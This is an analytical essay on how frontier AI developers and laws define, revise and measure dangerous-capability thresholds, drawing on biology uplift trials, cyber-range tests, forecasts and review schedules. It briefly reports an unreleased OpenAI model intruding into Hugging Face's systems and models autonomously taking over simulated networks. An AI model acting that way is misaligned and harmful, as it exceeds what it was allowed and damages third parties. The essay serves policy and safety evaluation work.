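The Code's phrase "lowering barriers to entry" nearly describes a falling attacker threshold, but the Code leaves each developer to decide whose barriers count and how low they must fall. Developers must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one their model has not reached. Critical is the top level of OpenAI's framework, so after Astra the company seems to need a further cyber tier to satisfy this rule. Without one, the scale will stop distinguishing between cases, as the CVSS impact ratings did with Heartbleed. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a free template for the kind of document the Code requires, written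 for an imaginary developer.

SB 53 describes the quality of the help instead of the person who receives it. "Expert-level assistance" counts whether it goes to a student or to a trained chemist, so the law doesn't need to define a novice. This is a drawback for a taxonomy, because expert-level help may be useless to someone who can't carry out the instructions. The definition's cyber clause would apparently exclude a skilled criminal who supervises the model closely, even if the model did most of the work.

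The law's baseline is its exclusion for public information. This baseline changes as new information appears in books and on websites, but not merely because another company's model will give the same answer. In the example above, model E would not be excused on the grounds that model D exists.

SB 53 covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework sets its threshold at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic also handles the statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. A company can therefore have two descriptions of the same danger in force at once, so a taxonomy that cites "OpenAI's threshold" should name the document it comes from.

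SB 53 and the Code both require developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. SB 53 also requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors, and the Code normally requires independent evaluation of the most capable models. From 2027, a California state department will each year recommend updates to the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but its review won't cover the description of the harm. Neither SB 53 nor the Code stops a developer from changing a threshold while judging a model.

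### How the companies have revised their thresholds

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group approves the descriptions of how each harm could happen and recommends decisions. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", so the practical meaning of a threshold can change without new wording.

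The people who apply the text can change too. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained.

| Date | Policy | Change | Developer's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Turned the threshold for autonomous replication into a checkpoint that prompts more tests; added one for AI research | The replication abilities first considered did not justify stronger safeguards |
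| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Added a CBRN threshold for help to moderately resourced state programmes; split the AI research threshold in two | To clarify which abilities need more than the current safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Dropped persuasion; moved nuclear and radiological risks to a research list; split up model autonomy; removed the "low" and "medium" levels | New criteria for tracking; the two levels had played no operational part |
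| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Rewrote the policy; turned some commitments into recommendations for the whole industry | One company's pause might leave the least careful developers in front |
| May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Reworded the novel-weapons threshold | "To better track the threat model of concern" |
| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Reworded the AI research threshold | The threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize" |

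Google DeepMind has mostly added risks to its framework. The first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research (Google DeepMind, 2024). The February 2025 version added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.0 added harmful manipulation that September and, according to Google DeepMind, narrowed the definitions to the threats that need the strictest governance. Version 3.1 introduced "tracked capability levels" in some domains. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, version 3.1 was the only version without a press release. The company announced the new levels in a note added to its blog post from the previous September.

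Some of these changes altered the description of the attacker. In March 2025, Anthropic's upper weapons threshold concerned state programmes. The current one concerns a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, which describes far more possible attackers. OpenAI's 2023 text had a "medium" level for help to existing experts with known threats, and its Critical level included help that would let anyone, trained or not, create a known threat. Version 2 has neither provision. An auditor who compared only the list of categories would miss both companies' changes.

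#### Persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the test OpenAI introduced in 2025, which requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that persuasion did not meet these criteria, but did not go through them one by one. It argued that many of the problems need solutions across society, and pointed to its ban on political manipulation with its products, its investigations of misuse and its support for laws on labelling AI content.

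Zvi Mowshowitz, in his commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was downgrading important risks. He granted that society has to respond to many kinds of persuasion. But the 2023 persuasion thresholds described a much stronger ability, with a High level equivalent to a person who could change a whole country and a Critical level beyond that. A developer needs to watch for such an ability before it appears, and public labelling of AI content would do little against it.

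The objection is persuasive, because the size of the harm at those upper levels could easily meet OpenAI's definition of "severe". OpenAI could have argued more convincingly that nobody knew how to measure the ability. The category has since returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that the EU Code requires signatories to assess.

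### Whether thresholds move when models reach them

Critics of these revisions suspect that companies change a threshold when it is about to become a burden, and the order of events gives some support to this suspicion.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the existing threshold for AI research, but that it was becoming difficult to rule out a crossing with confidence and that doing so depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced its whole safety policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic said it made the change because a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe if others carried on.

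The new AI research threshold referred to AI doubling the rate of progress. In April Anthropic specified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. That is harder to meet, because doubling researchers' output doesn't necessarily double progress. In July Anthropic added that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been much slower without AI.

Both clarifications narrowed the threshold, but four months after the July change Anthropic declared that it had met the narrower version. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's stock-market filing of 10 November, in which Anthropic based the declaration on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its judgement that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself.

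The novel-weapons threshold is a more troubling case for a taxonomy. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the May 2026 wording is too narrow because it covers only a model that can replace scarce experts. A model that made ordinary specialists much faster, for example, might not cross the threshold. Anthropic's published reason for the change, that the new text better matches the threat of concern, is too general for an outsider to test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the change and assesses the company's models by the new wording.

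OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company would "evolve" its safety framework, 11 days after it had found that its unreleased model Astra might be Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, gives a second cause for the change, an intrusion by another unreleased OpenAI model into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then designated Astra as Critical under the old threshold.

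But OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and kept its largest planned training run on hold, but continued some training and evaluation that met the controls. Whether this met the framework's requirement depends on whether safeguards announced in a blog post during the assessment count as specified.

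Timing alone doesn't show whether a revision is honest. Nobody has to decide what "double the rate of progress" means until models get close to it, so real ambiguities tend to surface just when developers are tempted to exploit them. An auditor can better judge a revision by asking whether it made the threshold harder to cross, and whether the latest model would have been judged differently under the old text. A developer that answers both questions publicly leaves much less room for suspicion.

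### Rules that make a convenient revision harder

Publishing the reasons for a change is the easiest safeguard, and its usefulness depends on how specific the reasons are. When Anthropic downgraded its autonomous-replication threshold in 2024, it said that the abilities in question did not warrant the stronger safeguards, which is a reason others could dispute. A taxonomy can require the maintainer to record the old value, the new value, the evidence that prompted the change and every earlier decision that the new value would have reversed. This takes some writing time, and for biological and chemical entries, attackers could learn from a detailed reason which obstacle is gone. In those cases the maintainer can publish only the direction of the change and show the details to a trusted reviewer.

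Readers also need the old and new text side by side. A developer's own change log is a weak substitute, and Zvi Mowshowitz warned readers in 2025 that OpenAI's was incomplete. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4, but lists none for versions 2.0, 2.1 and 3.0, which added, split or rewrote thresholds. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be hard to read. A table matching each old threshold to its replacement takes more work to prepare but would show what the developer had removed.

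Outside reviewers who can publish their conclusions are useful because they can catch weak arguments that insiders have accepted. METR judged in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about that risk. METR criticised a staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

The review arrangements still leave a gap because they cover the company's assessment of its models, not the rewording of thresholds. Anthropic requires a full outside review only when a report has significant redactions and covers a model that crosses the AI research threshold, although its trust can request a review at any time. The November determination was based on expected progress and not on a particular model, so it isn't obvious that this requirement now applies.

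Outside review also takes time and requires access to information. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days and shows them nearly everything. It excludes organisations with a financial stake in the company and tries to avoid those that depend entirely on review work for their income, which shrinks an already small pool of experts. A taxonomy maintainer could reduce the burden by sending out only the changes that remove an entry or make a threshold harder to cross.

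#### No changes during an assessment

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have a rule against changing a threshold while using it to judge a model. Computer security offers a precedent for waiting. For the Heartbleed vulnerability, the National Vulnerability Database kept the official score and published a warning beside it, so readers could see both the score and the reason to distrust it. The correction came only with the next version of CVSS.

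Under an AI policy, the wording in force when evaluators first test a model could apply until the developer has made its release decision and published the results. A new wording would apply only to models whose tests begin after it takes effect. If the developer thinks the old threshold is mistaken, it would judge the model under both wordings and publish both verdicts, but follow the old wording.

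Suppose the developer in the earlier example finds that model C adds 11 points and then realises that the 10-point limit was stricter than intended. The developer can propose a 15-point limit for model D, but model C still gets the safeguards.

The main drawback of the rule is that a developer may have to act on a threshold it believes is wrong, perhaps delaying a harmless model. Companies that release often may have a model under assessment at nearly all times, so the rule has to apply to each model separately rather than freeze the whole policy. It must also define when an assessment starts. Otherwise, a developer could run informal tests, see the result and change the text before the official tests begin.

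The freeze should prevent the developer from loosening the threshold, but not from tightening it. If new evidence shows that novices can do what the policy assumed only experts could, the developer should be able to tighten the threshold the same day, because waiting for the next model would leave people exposed to a danger the developer already knows about.

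## Measuring whether a threshold has fallen

A developer can tighten a threshold the day evidence arrives only if someone recognises that evidence. A test shows that certain people, or a model working alone, completed a certain task under certain conditions. No test measures an attacker threshold directly, so the maintainer has to infer from these results whether a lower actor tier can now cause the harm.

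That inference requires adding a budget to the definition. The threshold is then the lowest tier whose chance of success within the stated budget reaches the cut-off. An entry might set the budget at eight weeks and $5,000, and the cut-off at 20%.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what any AI safety test measured and what claims that measurement supports. Most studies with human participants measure uplift, but a threshold depends on the success rate.

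### Trials with novices

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model. If the two groups' results differ by more than chance would produce, the difference is due to the model.

The non-profit Active Site ran the largest such laboratory trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 worked with the internet alone and 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The tasks were modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, and used a virus not known to cause disease. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from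 a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was well within chance (*P* = 0.76).

People with models did better on other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked, more people succeeded with models than without. Pooling all the tasks, the team estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls this a positive trend. This estimate is weaker evidence than the main result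 because the team designed the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

The conditions were easier than a real attacker's in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But participants could use the models only during their four-hour sessions and had to stop after eight weeks. Two in five participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to check.

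#### The same models on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a very different result. The researchers, mainly from the company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

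The paper's summary describes this as "4.16×" more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is an accuracy of 18%. Novices with models were therefore about three and a half times as accurate, and a maintainer who copied "four times" into a record would overstate the effect.

On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Experts who used the internet but no models scored 22.2%. The only benchmark on which models did not raise novices' scores was a long virology design task, where novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. Everyone doing that task was given the paper describing the method, so they did not have to find the method themselves. The choice of baseline matters here as much as it does in company policies.

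The study had 57 participants, but the sample for each type of task was smaller. Ten people without a science background answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who could program, typically did one coding task each. Only the coding tasks used random assignment. The study found that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. This suggests that safeguards may not stop attackers from getting help, though a test question may trigger fewer refusals than an open request for help with a weapon.

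#### Why the results differ

The two studies counted different things as success. Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers, while Hong and colleagues required physical samples that passed a measurement, in three separate tasks. Their laboratory trial also produced one yes-or-no result per person and only nine successes in total, so a real effect could easily go unnoticed. The age of the models doesn't explain the difference in results, because participants in both studies could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

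*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) used participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to check whether novices lacked hands-on skill, which a model cannot supply, as many readers had concluded. The original analysis counted 56 participants with models as choosing the right DNA pieces for the assembly task because their orders included those pieces. The notebooks showed that only 33 used the right combination in their last attempt, 29 of those also used a suitable method, and 12 succeeded.

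The success rate at the bench was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56). The 29 were probably more careful than the rest, so 41% is likely too high for an average participant. Still, many people failed because they followed a wrong plan, and the models had often given wrong advice.

Whether people failed because of bad advice or poor lab technique matters a great deal for a threshold, since better models can fix bad advice much sooner than clumsy pipetting. If all 60 people who ordered materials had worked from a correct plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better.

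Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support, since more than half the internet-only group learned to grow human cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. But fewer than 7% of that group finished all three core tasks, so combining basic skills was still a serious obstacle for novices.

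### What a trial that finds nothing can rule out

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. To compare success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, whose average is *p̄*, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

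For a rise from 5% to 10%, the numerator is (0.730 + 0.312)², or about 1.086. Dividing by 0.05² gives about 435 people per group, or 870 in all, which is nearly six times as many as Active Site recruited.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,319 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 5% | 15% | 141 |
| 5% | 25% | 49 |

A one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, needs about 343 people per group to detect the rise from 5% to 10%. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test and planned for a much larger effect, from 18.8% to 40.4%, for which 75 people per group are enough. Far fewer people finished than they had expected. They calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

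The absence of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that the threshold stands. The success rate of the group with models is more useful, because the maintainer can compare it with the cut-off. Four successes among 77 people are consistent with a true rate between roughly 1% and 13%. What follows depends on the taxonomy:

- With a cut-off of 50%, even the top of the range is far too low, so the trial is good evidence that novices with mid-2025 models were below the threshold for this laboratory work.
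- With a cut-off of 10%, the trial doesn't settle the matter.
- With a cut-off of 1%, novices had probably already reached it for these tasks, with or without a model.

Showing that a success rate is very low takes many participants. If none of *n* participants succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. To show that novices succeed less than 1% of the time, researchers would have to test about 300 of them and see no successes.

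### Capability tests

Testing a model without human participants is much quicker. In an automated test, software marks the model's answers or checks whether the model has broken into a practice system. In an expert-graded test, specialists mark the model's answers or plans. They can recognise a good plan that differs from the expected one, but they may misjudge what a beginner could do with it.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in April 2026, describes a test on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, and it did so in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had averaged more than 16 steps.

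The Last Ones was weakly defended. AISI then built Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, never did so.

A score of three out of ten does not mean that an attacker with the model would succeed 30% of the time. Ten attempts are too few to estimate even the model's own success rate precisely, and it could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. In the April test, the model also started inside the network, faced no defenders and incurred no penalty for setting off alarms. For Zero Energy, AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which an attacker using the public version would have to get around.

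Other differences make a score too low. AISI limited each attempt in April to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. A real attacker can also search thousands of networks for a weak one, while the model had to attack the one it was given.

People can also get less out of a model than it achieves alone. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the best model scored 60.5% by itself on one set of laboratory questions, while novices who could use several models scored 42.2%. On another test the novices did better than any model alone, so no fixed adjustment converts a model's score into a novice's. The problem is smaller for a cyber agent that works without supervision, since its user only has to set it up, give it a target and pay for the tokens.

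The clearest example of why a score should not be read as a success rate comes from biology. In a post on lessons from the laboratory trial, METR (2026) notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Novices in the trial had o3 available for all eight weeks, but their completion rate did not measurably improve.

Newer biology tests cover more of the work but still fall short of testing an attack. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test, based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. Another measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) presents a narrower test, done with SecureBio, of whether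 agents can recreate specialised biological software whose developers published only some of the details. Success would be a reason to revise the access field in a threshold record, because withholding a tool would no longer keep it from attackers, but it would not show that attackers could make anything dangerous with the tool.

Low scores used to be the most informative result because, as METR points out, developers could help rule out a risk by showing that a model did worse than experts on biology tests. Current models beat experts on most of those tests, and a high score does not settle whether the risk exists. Models are also close to the maximum score on some cyber tests. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports success rates near 100% on the longest tasks in its standard set, even with a tight limit on tokens.

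A high score is still a good reason to review an entry. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after the Zero Energy result. That is a sensible response to a capability test because it can be done before anyone decides which attackers can reproduce the result.

### Incident data

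Incident data covers whole attacks by real attackers on real targets. Its main weakness is that investigators mostly see successes. Suppose 1,000 novices attempt an attack and 1% succeed, while 20 experts attempt it and half succeed. Investigators who see only the successes will find ten cases from each group, although each expert was 50 times as likely to succeed. Without the number of attempts, case files can't show whether a tier has reached the cut-off.

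Companies that run AI models can see some failed attempts, as Anthropic did in its study of 832 banned accounts, but they can't see what an attacker does with a downloaded model on a private computer. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that Anthropic acknowledged users had asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens. Such requests are evidence of interest, but not of the ability to carry out the instructions.

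Investigators also have trouble establishing who the attacker was and what help they had. They may be able to tell from a victim's logs which commands ran, but not whether a person or a model wrote them. The attacker in the water-utility intrusion had "no demonstrated knowledge" of industrial control systems, but that description would also fit an expert who hadn't yet needed to use their expertise. Victims may also not disclose an attack.

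For very rare harms, the count of successful attacks is usually zero, which is weak evidence about whether the threshold has fallen. If 30 people had secretly tried to release a pathogen and all had failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%. The actual number of attempts is unknown and may be zero.

### When the tested model is out of date

A team of four spent more than a year setting up Active Site's trial. According to METR, developers launched four new frontier models during the eight weeks it ran. Participants finished work on 22 August 2025, but the paper is dated 18 February 2026, and by the time a maintainer could read the result, attackers had better models than the participants had used.

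A model can change while keeping the same name. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Claude Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, a difference that could easily be chance. But it also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which the earlier checkpoint had failed to do. A threshold record should therefore name the checkpoint if the developer discloses it.

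A safety margin is the simplest way to allow for the delay. Suppose the cut-off is 20%, the next trial result will arrive a year after the last trial collected its data, and novices' success rate could double in that time. The maintainer should then treat the threshold as fallen once a trial finds a rate of 10%. The margin depends on an assumed rate of improvement, which can be too low. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. The following February it revised this to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded both trends, so a margin based on the November estimate would have been too small.

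Repeating part of an old trial can show whether its result still applies. When a trial identifies the steps at which people failed, the maintainer can test each new model on the computer-based steps, using the participants' original questions. This takes days instead of months. In the laboratory trial, choosing the DNA pieces is such a step, and a model that gets it right removes one of the known causes of failure. The repeat test can't measure how well people then do the physical work, so it can show that the old result is too low but not what the new result would be.

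METR proposes running full trials about every six months alongside the faster tests. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that was fixed cost, and adding another model for the same participants would be straightforward. METR's proposal assumes that a developer can strengthen a model's safeguards after release if a trial turns out badly.

That assumption fails for open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published with the company's first such model, describes a small biological uplift trial that involved no laboratory work and used another AI model as the baseline. The trial found no statistically significant difference, but it would probably have missed a moderate difference because it was so small. Because nobody can reverse an open-weight release, the margin has to cover every improvement in tools and technique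 that attackers might later add to the model.

#### Forecasts

Forecasts can fill the gap between trials, and Active Site's trial provided an unusual chance to check them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's result before it was known. The forecasters included virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

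| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, which fits the tendency of specialists to underrate skills they use every day. There were only 17 of them, so the ranking of the groups is uncertain, but their error is a reason not to let subject experts set a novice threshold alone.

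After seeing the result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with models would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If Rodriguez and colleagues are right about the newer models, the 7% forecast may be too low.

Forecasters can also estimate the link between laboratory skill and harm, which no trial measures. Parry and colleagues asked them about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 0.7% when the forecasters imagined a new trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. These are opinions about an event with almost no precedent, so a maintainer should use them to decide which entries to examine first and not as measured risks.

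### An evidence ladder

The ladder below orders evidence from least to most direct. The letters are the evidence grades from the threshold record and indicate the kind of evidence, not its strength.

| Evidence | Grade | What it justifies changing |
|---|---|---|
| Experts or forecasters think a lower tier can now succeed | D | The confidence and expiry date; the maintainer starts a review |
| A model alone passes a relevant capability test | B | The model and compute fields; for an attack the model runs by itself, a provisional lower tier |
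| People from the lower tier pass computer-based tasks | A, for those tasks | The knowledge and planning the attack requires, but not hands-on skill |
| People from the lower tier complete physical or live parts of the attack | A, for those parts | Hands-on skill and time; the tier too, if the untested parts are known to be easier |
| People from the lower tier complete the whole attack under observation | A | The tier and the chance of success |
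| Investigators confirm an incident and identify the attacker's skill and tools | C | Any claim that the tier cannot do it; the tier itself if the cut-off is very low or the number of attempts is known |

Direct evidence doesn't automatically outweigh less direct evidence. Active Site's trial was a better guide than test scores to what novices could do with models from mid-2025, but it doesn't outweigh a test of a 2026 model on the exact step where the earlier models failed. A large, careful study of computer-based tasks may also be better evidence than a laboratory trial with ten people. Evidence about one obstacle applies only to that obstacle. Zhang and colleagues' results support recording that novices can now solve many problems that used to need a specialist, but they don't justify changing "hands-on skill" to "none".

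For many digital harms, a maintainer can obtain the kind of evidence described in the fifth row at modest cost. For example, a maintainer could ask a few dozen beginners to clone a consenting person's voice and then play the results to listeners. This would raise the grade of the voice-cloning threshold from B to A. With permission, a company could let novices and their agents attack a copy of its network while its security staff defend it.

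### Harms too grave to wait for

Researchers can't test the whole attack when the harm is a pandemic, and waiting for a confirmed incident would defeat the purpose of the policy. Trials can't measure the relevant success rates either. To show that the rate is below a cut-off of 0.1%, researchers would need to test about 3,000 novices, and all of them would have to fail.

Testing the steps separately with harmless substitutes is the best available method, and it is what Active Site did, but the results are hard to combine. Suppose an attack has three steps and 10% of novices can complete each one. If success at each step is independent of the others, 0.1% of novices complete all three, but if the same people succeed every time, 10% do. Multiplying the rates could therefore understate the share of novices who can complete the attack by a factor of 100. Trials should follow the same people through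 as many steps as possible and report how many completed all of them.

The burden of proof should also shift for catastrophic harms. For an ordinary harm, the maintainer keeps the existing tier until there is good evidence for a lower one. For a catastrophic harm, the maintainer should keep a high tier only while they can name at least one step that people in the lower tiers still fail even when using current models, and cite a recent test of that step. Under this rule, the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 would have forced a review of the smallpox threshold 14 years before the WHO committee recorded its new judgement.

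Developers need to start building safeguards just as early. METR notes that developers' filters against biological misuse probably took teams of engineers months to build. A developer that starts only when a trial finds a problem will either delay its release or go ahead without safeguards.

The main objection to such a rule is that it will lower every grave entry to "novice" as soon as the tests get old, and policy writers will no longer be able to use the tiers to decide where to concentrate effort. The maintainer can reduce this problem by recording two values, a best estimate of the threshold and a lower, precautionary one for setting policy. If the best estimate for an entry is "expert team" and the precautionary value is "trained individual", the next reviewer can see that the entry needs a new test more urgently than one where the two values agree.

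## Deciding when to revise

New evidence can make an entry wrong at any time, but no maintainer can re-examine every entry every day. A review can start on a scheduled date, after an event the maintainer defined in advance, or when a record reaches its expiry date.

A fixed calendar, such as the annual reviews in SB 53 and the EU Code, lets people plan the work and includes entries that nobody has complained about. It fails when something changes just after a review, as when Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002 shortly after one of MITRE's half-yearly ATT&CK releases. Reviews can also become a formality, for example when a committee confirms 80 values in one afternoon.

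A defined event can start a review within days, but only if someone notices it and agrees that it counts. The synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 was public, yet no rule connected it to the assumptions about smallpox. Some changes also happen gradually, without any event that would trigger a review. If the cost of running an agent falls by 5% a month, it drops by almost half in a year.

A threshold value with an expiry date lapses if nobody acts, whereas under the other two triggers it stays in force. The most common failure is that a maintainer extends the date out of habit, without looking for new evidence. If many records lapse together, the policy may also have no usable thresholds, so it should name a fallback, such as the precautionary value.

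The period should run from the date of the evidence. For Active Site's trial, a one-year period would have been half over before the result was published.

### How much changes between two reviews

METR defines a model's *time horizon* as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) over *m* months.

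| Time between reviews | Doublings | Growth in the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 24 months | 6.7 | 102 times |

If the best model has a horizon of 10 hours at one yearly review, the trend implies about 100 hours at the next.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% change in the doubling time either way would put six-month growth between 2.9 and 3.6 times and yearly growth between 8 and 13 times. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that matters little when choosing a review interval.

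The horizon describes what a model can do, not what a novice can do with it, so it still doesn't measure an attacker threshold. Progress on software also may not carry over to other work. The research group Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even for software, at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

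Equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

An entry's threshold changes only when the skill or resources an attacker needs cross the cut-off between tiers. A tenfold increase in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete leaves a biological entry unchanged if novices still fail at the same laboratory step, while a small improvement may lower a cyber entry by a whole tier if it lets an agent finish the last step of an intrusion. Maintainers can use the growth rate of task length to decide how soon to review an entry, but they need evidence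 about that entry to set a new value. Three to six months is a sensible interval for an attack that agents can run by themselves, and a year may be enough where the main obstacle is a scarce material.

### Key lengths as thresholds with an end date

Cryptographers have long attached end dates to estimates of what an attacker can do. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* expresses the effort needed to break an encryption method as its *security strength*, in bits. Breaking a method with *X* bits of strength takes 2^(*X*−1) trials on average, so each extra bit doubles the work. Breaking a method with 112 bits of strength takes 2³² (about 4.3 billion) times as much work as breaking one with 80 bits.

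RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very long number. Attackers have much faster methods than trying every key, so an RSA key has to be far longer than its strength in bits.

| RSA key | Strength | Plan in 2005 | Later plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 80 bits at most | Acceptable until the end of 2010 | Deprecated from 2011, disallowed from 2014 |
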